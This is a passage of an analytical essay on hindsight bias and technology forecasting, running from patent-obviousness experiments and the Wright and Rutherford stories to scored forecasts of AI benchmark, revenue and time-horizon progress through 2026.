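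A difference between two groups does not show which group is wrong. The law doesn't settle the question either. Mandel observes in *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008) that Congress never specified how much ingenuity an invention needs to be patentable. A better standard would be to give the problem to skilled people who don't know the answer and count how many solve it.

### The toothbrush experiment

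Lunney and Johnson ran their own version of Mandel's experiment, about designing a cheap toothbrush that would match floss between the teeth and an ultrasonic brush behind them. Among students who didn't know the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who read a description of the real invention. This 22-point hindsight effect was smaller than Mandel's.

They then told another 50 students that somebody had solved the problem, and described four possible designs. Only one was real, and the students did not know which. They told a further 50 students the same thing, but first had them write down how they would solve the problem themselves.

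| Design, in the order students read them | Students who called it obvious | Students who called it obvious after writing their own idea |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 56% |
| Second (the real invention) | 38% | 58% |
| Third | 16% | 18% |
| Fourth | 6% | 48% |

Only 38% of students called the real toothbrush obvious when it was one of four candidates. Lunney and Johnson could not tell whether this was because the students did not know which design had succeeded or because they had three alternatives to compare it with. The order of the designs may also have mattered, since students in that group found each one much less obvious than the one before.

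The students who first wrote down their own ideas had at least tried to approach the problem as an inventor would, and 58% of them called the real design obvious. Lunney and Johnson point out that this is statistically indistinguishable from the 70% among students with full hindsight. They suggest that outsiders normally overestimate how hard technical problems are, and that hindsight corrects for this. But 58% is slightly closer to the 48% among students who knew nothing of the solution, and the groups were too small to show which figure it matches.

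One detail of their results supports Mandel. Thirteen of the 50 students in the last group could not think of a solution or left the space blank. After reading the four designs, all 13 called at least one of them obvious, and seven called the real one obvious. Their own failure to find a solution minutes earlier did not stop them from calling one obvious, although they could consistently have believed that an expert would have seen what they had missed.

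### How the other paths disappear

Judge Giles Rich once suggested imagining the inventor in a workshop with the prior art hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson add that the walls must hold all of it, including the documents that turned out to be useless. The task may look impossible with every document on the wall, but it looks trivial if someone takes down all but the three that the inventor ended up needing. People do something like this when they look back from a finished invention. They see which earlier facts mattered and no longer notice the ones that pointed elsewhere.

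The Supreme Court seems to have reasoned from hindsight in *Graham v. John Deere*, the case that produced the framework Mandel tested, although it warned against hindsight later in the same opinion. William Graham had rearranged the parts of a plow that had to ride over buried rocks, and the new arrangement broke and wore out less. At the time, nobody knew all the reasons why. During the lawsuit, Graham's lawyer proposed that it worked because the plow's shank could now flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a person of ordinary skill who knew that more flexing would help would immediately see what to do. But that fact was the insight behind the invention, and people had worked it out only afterwards. The plow may have been obvious for other reasons, but this argument doesn't show that it was.

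Knowing the answer also makes it hard to imagine not knowing it. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of famous tunes. They predicted that listeners would recognise half the tunes, but the listeners recognised 3%.

Tan (2023), in *The Road Not Taken*, applies this idea to whole fields of technology. In an unfamiliar field, inventors face many possible paths and have little idea which will succeed. Once one path has worked, it is hard to see why anyone would have preferred another. There are fewer plausible alternatives to forget in a familiar field, because inventors already know enough to tell which paths are likely to work. Tan therefore predicts that patent examiners are most likely to overestimate how obvious an invention was when its inventor ventured into unfamiliar technology, even though we might expect pioneering work to look the least obvious.

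Tan studied accepted and rejected patent applications. For inventions that an examiner had rejected as obvious, Tan collected the applicants' counterarguments by hand and recorded whether the examiner then reversed the rejection. A reversal suggests that the first judgement was a mistake, because the same examiner changed their mind after reading the applicant's case. But a reversal alone doesn't show whether the mistake came from hindsight or from misunderstanding the technology, which is probably more common in unfamiliar fields.

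Hindsight can also have the opposite effect. Burk and Lemley note in *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* (2002) that when something people had thought feasible turns out harder than expected, we may later underestimate what skilled people could do at the time.

One check on hindsight is to ask why nobody else made the invention. In 1897 a US appeals court upheld a patent on an improvement to sewing machine bearings, though it admitted that the improvement now seemed "a very simple thing to do". The manufacturers' many mechanics had failed to think of it for 20 years, including those at a company whose machines already had braces they could easily have adapted. That company went on to use the improvement in more than nine million machines. The mechanics' failure is good evidence that the invention wasn't obvious, because it happened before anyone knew the answer.

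Such evidence has limits. Mandel explains that a long-unmet need is strong evidence only if skilled people had recognised it and had enough time and money to work on it. This kind of evidence is also uncommon. Over one 18-month period, only 12% of the reported court decisions on obviousness included evidence that others had tried and failed.

### Was scaling up language models the obvious path?

Many people now say that the obvious way to build capable AI was to scale up language models, which means making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. The early results that pointed in this direction are easier to recall today than the reasons serious researchers preferred other approaches, such as systems that learned by playing games, programs built on explicit logic, or robots that learned from the physical world. If Tan is right, people will overestimate obviousness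 the most in cases like this one, because the field was new and had many plausible paths.

The claim may still be true. Some researchers did argue for scaling early on, and their results at the time may have supported them strongly. To find out, we would have to compare scaling with the other approaches, using the evidence that supporters of each had at the time. We could also check whether laboratories that knew of the early results and could afford to scale up spent their money on something else. If they did, scaling was probably not obvious to them. Laboratories that could not afford it are much weaker evidence, because their researchers may have found scaling obvious but lacked the money to try it.

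## What forecasts of earlier technologies show

To find out whether an advance was foreseeable, we have to read what people wrote before it happened. This avoids relying on faulty memory, but somebody still has to choose which documents to read. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Muehlhauser complained that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly. Even if both lists are accurate, a fairer test is to choose the sample first, such as every answer to a survey or every technology in a database, and only then check which forecasts came true.

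### Flight and nuclear fission

People who argue that experts miss breakthroughs just before they happen often tell two stories, one about powered flight and one about nuclear energy. The philosopher Toby Ord tells both in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky had used them earlier in an essay about AGI. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother Orville flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". By the next morning, in Ord's telling, the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and a few years later he was in charge of the first one.

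Ord concludes that an eminent scientist's confident denial is a reason to doubt that a technology is coming, but not something to bet our lives on. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that experts who say "fifty years" mostly mean that they can't see how to build the technology, which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He adds that people outside the leading project know even less, and thinks that confident predictions about timing are therefore rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

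The evidence for Wright's forecast is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he confessed to telling Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". Aird points out that Wright may have made the story up, misremembered it or been describing a moment of frustration. Hindsight bias would normally have made Wright remember being more hopeful than he was, which counts slightly in the story's favour. But an inventor speaking to a flying club has an obvious reason to stress how hopeless the problem had looked. Even if the story is true, it describes a remark to his brother and not a considered public forecast.

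The sources for Rutherford are much better. He spoke at a meeting of the British Association on September 11, 1933. Two days later, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried a cable from London reporting that he said experiments had proved hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, describes a warning to people who look for power in atomic transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Both are reporters' summaries, so we can't be sure of Rutherford's exact sentence, but he almost certainly used the word "moonshine".

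What he meant by it is less clear. Physicists at the time changed one element into another by firing particles at it, which took far more energy than it released. In a broadcast lecture, Rutherford said only that there was little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes", which was reasonable. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split further nuclei, so nobody has to keep supplying the particles. The *Nature* report predicts that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research", but does not connect it with power.

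In 1933 nobody knew of a nucleus that would behave like this. Scientists discovered uranium fission only after an experiment by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in 1938. Rutherford was wrong if he meant that atomic power was impossible, but the evidence he had gave him no strong reason to expect it within a decade. He had held this view for years. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, describes him as doubtful that anyone could harness the atom.

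His mistake, if it was one, fits a pattern described in *Technology Forecasting*, an essay about why pessimists go wrong. They picture one way a technology might be developed, find a step that looks too hard, and conclude that the technology will never exist. But only one route has to succeed, and it may not be the one they considered.

Ord qualifies this story in his footnotes, noting that historians disagree about exactly when Szilard had his idea and how much of the puzzle he had solved. Rutherford's confidence had also annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford called impossible, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. Ord also raises the possibility that Rutherford was deliberately hiding a potential weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. But someone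 can fear a weapon and still think it impractical, so this is weak evidence about whether he was sincere.

The Fermi quotation omits the most useful part of the conversation. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), Szilard told the physicist Isidor Rabi that he was worried about chain reactions, and Rabi asked Fermi about it. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When asked to explain, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when asked what "remote" meant, he said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

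This story, too, seems to come from later memories, in this case Szilard's. If Fermi did put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent, he may not have been mistaken, since events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky reports the estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is equivalent but sounds much worse. He also believes Fermi said a year later that fission power was fifty years off, but says he has lost the citation.

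Szilard recalled that he and Fermi disagreed about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. They could have disagreed about this even if they had agreed on how likely a chain reaction was.

### How much a few quotations can prove

Aird agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude, but thinks these cases support it less clearly than they suggest. The main weakness is how the cases were chosen. If experts had made 1,000 confident denials that some technology was near, there would be 10 failures to find if they were wrong 1% of the time, and 990 if they were wrong 99% of the time. Someone looking for four good examples could find them either way, so four examples are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. The AI researcher Stuart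 Russell also uses the Fermi story. Aird suggests that this overlap may simply be due to the writers influencing one another, but that clear failures by relevant experts may also be hard to find.

Readers defended the original argument in the comments on Aird's post. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases can be informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, the chance that the next one will do so is at least about 2%. That is a sensible lower bound, and 2% is enough to matter for a dangerous technology, but it is far from showing that surprise is normal.

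Another commenter argued that it makes little difference whether Fermi judged badly or merely spoke badly. If experts say "remote" in public when they privately put the chance at 10%, listening to them won't tell anyone that a breakthrough may be close. Aird accepted part of this but noted that the two problems have different remedies. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, fixes poor communication, but an expert with poor judgement may just give a more precise wrong answer.

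Nuclear weapons surprised most of the world in 1945, but governments had worked hard to keep them secret. Harry Truman learned of the American project only when he became president, and most of the people working on it did not know what it was for. The surprise is therefore better evidence about secret wartime projects than about technologies that companies develop in public.

These cases show that a technology can be close even when the leading expert says it is far away. They are not enough to judge how much weight to give the next expert who says so, because nobody has counted the times such predictions were right. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

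### The early optimism about AI

Early AI is the usual example of the opposite error, in which experts expect too much too soon. For a 2016 review, Muehlhauser read many old AI predictions in context in their original sources. He found that hype about human-level AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but people who retell the story commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

The worst case is a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach, which quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said so and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways too. It misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said that the robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said that his estimate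 at the time had been four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range dates from 1981.

Another often-cited prediction came in 1960 from Herbert Simon, also a founder of the field, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those that involve working in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. But a comparative advantage is only an advantage in relative cost, and people can have one even if machines can do every job. The context therefore changes our picture of the economy Simon expected, but does little to make his prediction about machines' abilities less wrong.

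Other predictions were as bold as people remember. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off explosive growth in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had become sixteen years later over eight years.

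A survey taken in 1972 is a better sample than any of these, because it includes the people whose answers nobody found worth quoting. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years (by 1992) | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years (1992 to 2022) | 32% |
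| In more than 50 years (after 2022) | 42% |

The 27% were wrong, and so were the next 32% on most views of what adult human intelligence requires, so nearly six in ten respondents were too optimistic. Yet the most distant answer was the most popular, even during years now remembered for their hype. The respondents read the same papers and shared the same hopes, so their answers amount to far fewer than 67 independent forecasts, and nobody seems to have asked how confident they were.

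Collected forecasts are not a random sample. About 70% of those in one collection that Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A trend in such a collection may only reflect who was making forecasts at the time.

Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have seen through the optimism at the time. He guesses that the main critic of the period, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, would have persuaded him, but says he can't be confident. That is about as much as he could fairly claim, since he already knew the optimists had been wrong.

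### Testing a forecasting rule on the past

A mechanical forecasting rule avoids some of these problems, because we can apply it to every technology in a database and count all the results. *Hindcasting* means testing a forecasting method on past outcomes using only data from before them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals.

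Their rule is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They assume that the cost of any technology tends to change by a steady percentage each year, with random shocks along the way. A steady percentage change becomes a steady step if we use the logarithm of the cost, which they call y:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly step, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n is that year's random shock. Statisticians call this a *random walk with drift*. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels unexpectedly expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the new, higher cost rather than from the old trend line.

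To make a forecast, take the average yearly step over the past m years and assume that it will continue for τ more years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and if each has variance K², then τ of them together have variance τK². The estimate of the average step will also be slightly off, because it comes from only m noisy years. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecast repeats the same mistake τ times, this adds τ²K²/m. The total is:

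Variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance of the forecast error is 10 + 100/10, or 20, times the variance of a single year's shock. Half comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the true trend. A longer history would reduce only the second half, so even a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly would have an error variance 10 times that of a single year's shock.

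The cost of solar panels, for example, had been falling by about 10% a year, and the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. From ten years of such data, the rule predicts that the cost after another ten years will be about 37% of today's. But the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √20, or 0.67, so the 95% range runs from about 10% of today's cost to about 140%. There is roughly a 7% chance that panels will cost more in ten years than they do now.

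Farmer and Lafond hindcast from every possible starting year, using only the previous six years of costs each time. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks tend to come in runs, with one bad year making another more likely. A corrected formula fitted the errors well at nearly every horizon. For ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, its expected squared error is about 35 times the yearly variance instead of 20 times. This nearly doubles the estimated chance that the solar panels get more expensive, to about 13%.

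This is a much better track record than a handful of quotations, because it includes every forecast the rule would have made and shows how large the errors were. Expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, by comparison, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But the test still involves some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The results are therefore better evidence about technologies that kept improving than about how often promising young technologies keep improving. Even for the technologies that remained, progress was somewhat slower than the rule predicted when it forecast more than about 11 years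 ahead.

Fast progress was also harder to forecast, because technologies that improved more quickly had larger shocks. Using more information has not improved forecasts much so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the rule with one that predicts costs from how much of a product the industry has made. The production-based rule did only slightly better, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

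The larger limitation is that the method requires a history of costs. There was no price per mile of powered flight to extrapolate in 1901, and no price per unit of nuclear energy in 1933. Extending the trend in conventional explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb, which used an energy source about a million times more concentrated. A physicist could have calculated that figure from the masses of atomic nuclei, but could not have calculated when someone would find a way to release the energy. The method also doesn't predict what people will do with a technology once it is cheap.

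### Models that have read only old text

Forecasts survive only for questions that somebody thought to ask at the time. Language models trained only on text from before a certain date might help fill the gaps, since in principle we can ask them anything. A modern model has been trained on text about later events, and simply telling it to speak as if it lived in the past does not work well, according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025).

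Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists some of these models, including Ranke-4B, a family with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. In the most relevant test, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured the probability that such models assigned to the words in short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The probabilities began to fall shortly before each model's cutoff date and were lower for events after it, whereas a modern model used for comparison showed no such fall.

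This is a useful check that the models have no information about later events, but it does not yet measure foreseeability. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tested a model of classical Chinese on histories of the years around 1840, found a similar rise in models whose training text continued past that date. One of them had even been trained on a collection that contained the test history. The measure mostly tracks how much text about a given year a model was trained on, so an event can score as surprising because the names are new rather than because the outcome was unlikely. A better test would compare the description of what happened with equally detailed descriptions of what could have happened instead.

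The models also have much less knowledge than the experts of their day had. *Chronologic* (2026) found that Talkie-1930, a model trained on old text, was the best at judging which of several answers a writer of the period would have given. But when the models had to write their own answers to historical knowledge questions, Talkie-1930 scored between 20 and 23, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Even if such a model gave nuclear fission a low probability, Rutherford might have had good reason to expect it.

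## How well recent AI progress was forecast

Forecasts of recent AI progress avoid many of the problems with the stories about Wright and Rutherford, because the people who collected the forecasts chose the questions in advance and kept every answer.

### The 2022 tournament

The forecasts of olympiad gold mentioned earlier came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity's survival and about nearer-term events that might be relevant to those threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they could revise their answers until October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

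Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting world events rather than computer science. Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave the name to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a geopolitical tournament, and a company called Good Judgment Inc now certifies others, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.

Four of the questions were about what AI could do. Three of these used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Besides the competition problems of MATH, these were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of passages several thousand words long. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

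| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off.

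The experts may have forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters because they understood AI better, but the climate questions suggest that they expected more from technology in general. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' higher expectations helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

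Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the rule that extended the trend.

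### Scoring a surprise

The most common way to score a probability is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Penalty = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. If we treat the olympiad gold as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84.

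The experts gave an AI winning gold a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%, and because it happened, their penalty was about 0.12 lower. If no AI had won gold, the penalties would have been 0.007 for the experts and 0.0005 for the superforecasters. The experts' advantage when one such event happens therefore offsets their disadvantage from about 17 that don't. This means 8.6% is a better forecast than 2.3% only if more than about one in 18 events of this kind happen, and we can't tell from a single gold medal how often they do.

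How strong the four AI results are as evidence when taken together depends on how closely they were linked. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models would improve. If that alone had decided the results, all four would have happened whenever the least likely one did, and the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and we can't calculate it without knowing how closely each forecaster thought the questions were linked.

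Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster at about the same time in 2024, when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who didn't expect reasoning models could have been wrong about several benchmarks at once. The four misses are good evidence that superforecasters underestimated language models, but they aren't four separate failures of judgement, because they share this cause.

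The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers therefore couldn't use accuracy to judge whose views of long-term danger to trust, as they had hoped to do. People who thought AI might destroy humanity were not clearly better or worse at these forecasts than people who thought the danger was tiny. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

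### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey asked people to look only about a year ahead. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025 for AI Digest, a website about AI progress that found most of them through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Indicator | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
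|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
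| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey, which changed two of the starting levels. People who answered after the announcement already knew about more than half of the eventual rise on FrontierMath.

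The forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too low for OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, so the close match may be partly luck. Some people also forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible, apparently because they hadn't checked what it was.

Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a benchmark that tests hacking skill. Some forecasters pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but didn't consider how quickly scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking might attract scrutiny. So part of the error came from misjudging how companies would behave, even though the question seemed to be about technology.

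The error in the revenue forecast was larger. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that explains only some of the gap. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from that base would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

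Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but they show that a forecast on the right side of 50% can score only a little better than a forecast of 50%.

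These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the participants of 2022 had, but they were looking one year ahead instead of nearly three, and they had seen language models improve for two more years. They were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so it is surprising that even they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Surprisingly, those who expected such machines by 2030 were also no more accurate than those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much.

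### One wrong number in a long forecast

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in that survey. Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called "biological anchors", is the best-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Its central date was in the 2050s, which many people in the field now think is about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to a single number.

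Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could match humans, using several comparisons with biology. These included the computing power of a human brain and all the computation in the brains of every animal that had ever lived. Cotra then estimated how fast *effective compute* was growing, meaning the amount of computation a company can afford multiplied by how efficiently its training methods use it. Together, the two estimates give a date by which such an AI could be trained.

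In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Ajeya Cotra's model with what had happened. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it had grown about 10.7 times. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they had expected training methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

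A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, or twelve factors of ten. The number of years it takes is:

Years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

At 3.6 times a year, this gives about 22 years, and at 10.7 times a year it gives about 12. If we correct only the efficiency of training methods, we get 13 years, so that input accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's full model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. The revision shows that the old inputs were wrong, but it can't confirm the new date, which is still a forecast.

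The evidence Cotra had in 2020 did not support an assumption that efficiency would improve by 200% a year. Cotra's estimate rested mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because researchers had been working directly on the score, whereas nobody could yet work directly on human-level AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy. But even the unadjusted 68% would have given 18 years in the simplified calculation, still well above 12.

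The evidence supported more uncertainty than Cotra's model expressed. Cotra wrote that the estimate of how fast efficiency would improve had received the least time of the model's four main components, yet the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people now expect. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out how little support the efficiency estimate had, but only as an aside in an argument about something else. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that efficiency would improve faster, and also said that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have been ranges.

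One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post suggested instead that, even with the right figure for efficiency, Cotra might have adjusted another input to reach the 2050s if social pressure had already made that feel like a respectable answer. The blog's author replied that there was only one relevant study to use, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter answered that Cotra gave about five reasons in 2022 for moving the date forward to 2040, and none was simply that training methods were improving faster. Those reasons show that the model could be adjusted, but not that anyone had adjusted it to fit a conclusion.

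MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the measured gains in efficiency come from methods that help more as companies use more computation. If so, training efficiency depends partly on the amount of computation, and a model that treats the two as separate inputs was wrong in its structure as well as in one of its numbers.

### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

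METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour and doubling roughly every seven months. A lecturer in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator* extended that trend and expected AI to manage a full day's intellectual work early in 2027. The trend implied a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, but METR reported that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks, but the lecturer's forecast was clearly too slow.

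Some people had noticed the faster pace by early 2026. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

The most precise forecasts concerned a stricter measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between April 20 and May 11, when the figure stood at 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The superforecasters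 expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

In a report on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, but without a number written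 down beforehand, his reaction is hard to distinguish from hindsight.

Benchmarks may overstate how much AI has improved at real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's trend would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario *AI 2027* projected. A forecast that was too low for METR's tests can therefore be too high for everyday research.

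Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that requires players to work out the rules for themselves, was equally fast but is weaker evidence about foresight. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At the launch, Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 1* had relayed a description of it as "the only unsaturated agentic AI benchmark". The jump can't prove that description right or wrong, because it was about models in March and wasn't a forecast. To know whether the jump was a surprise, we would need a probability that someone had given to a score like 70% by the end of the year.

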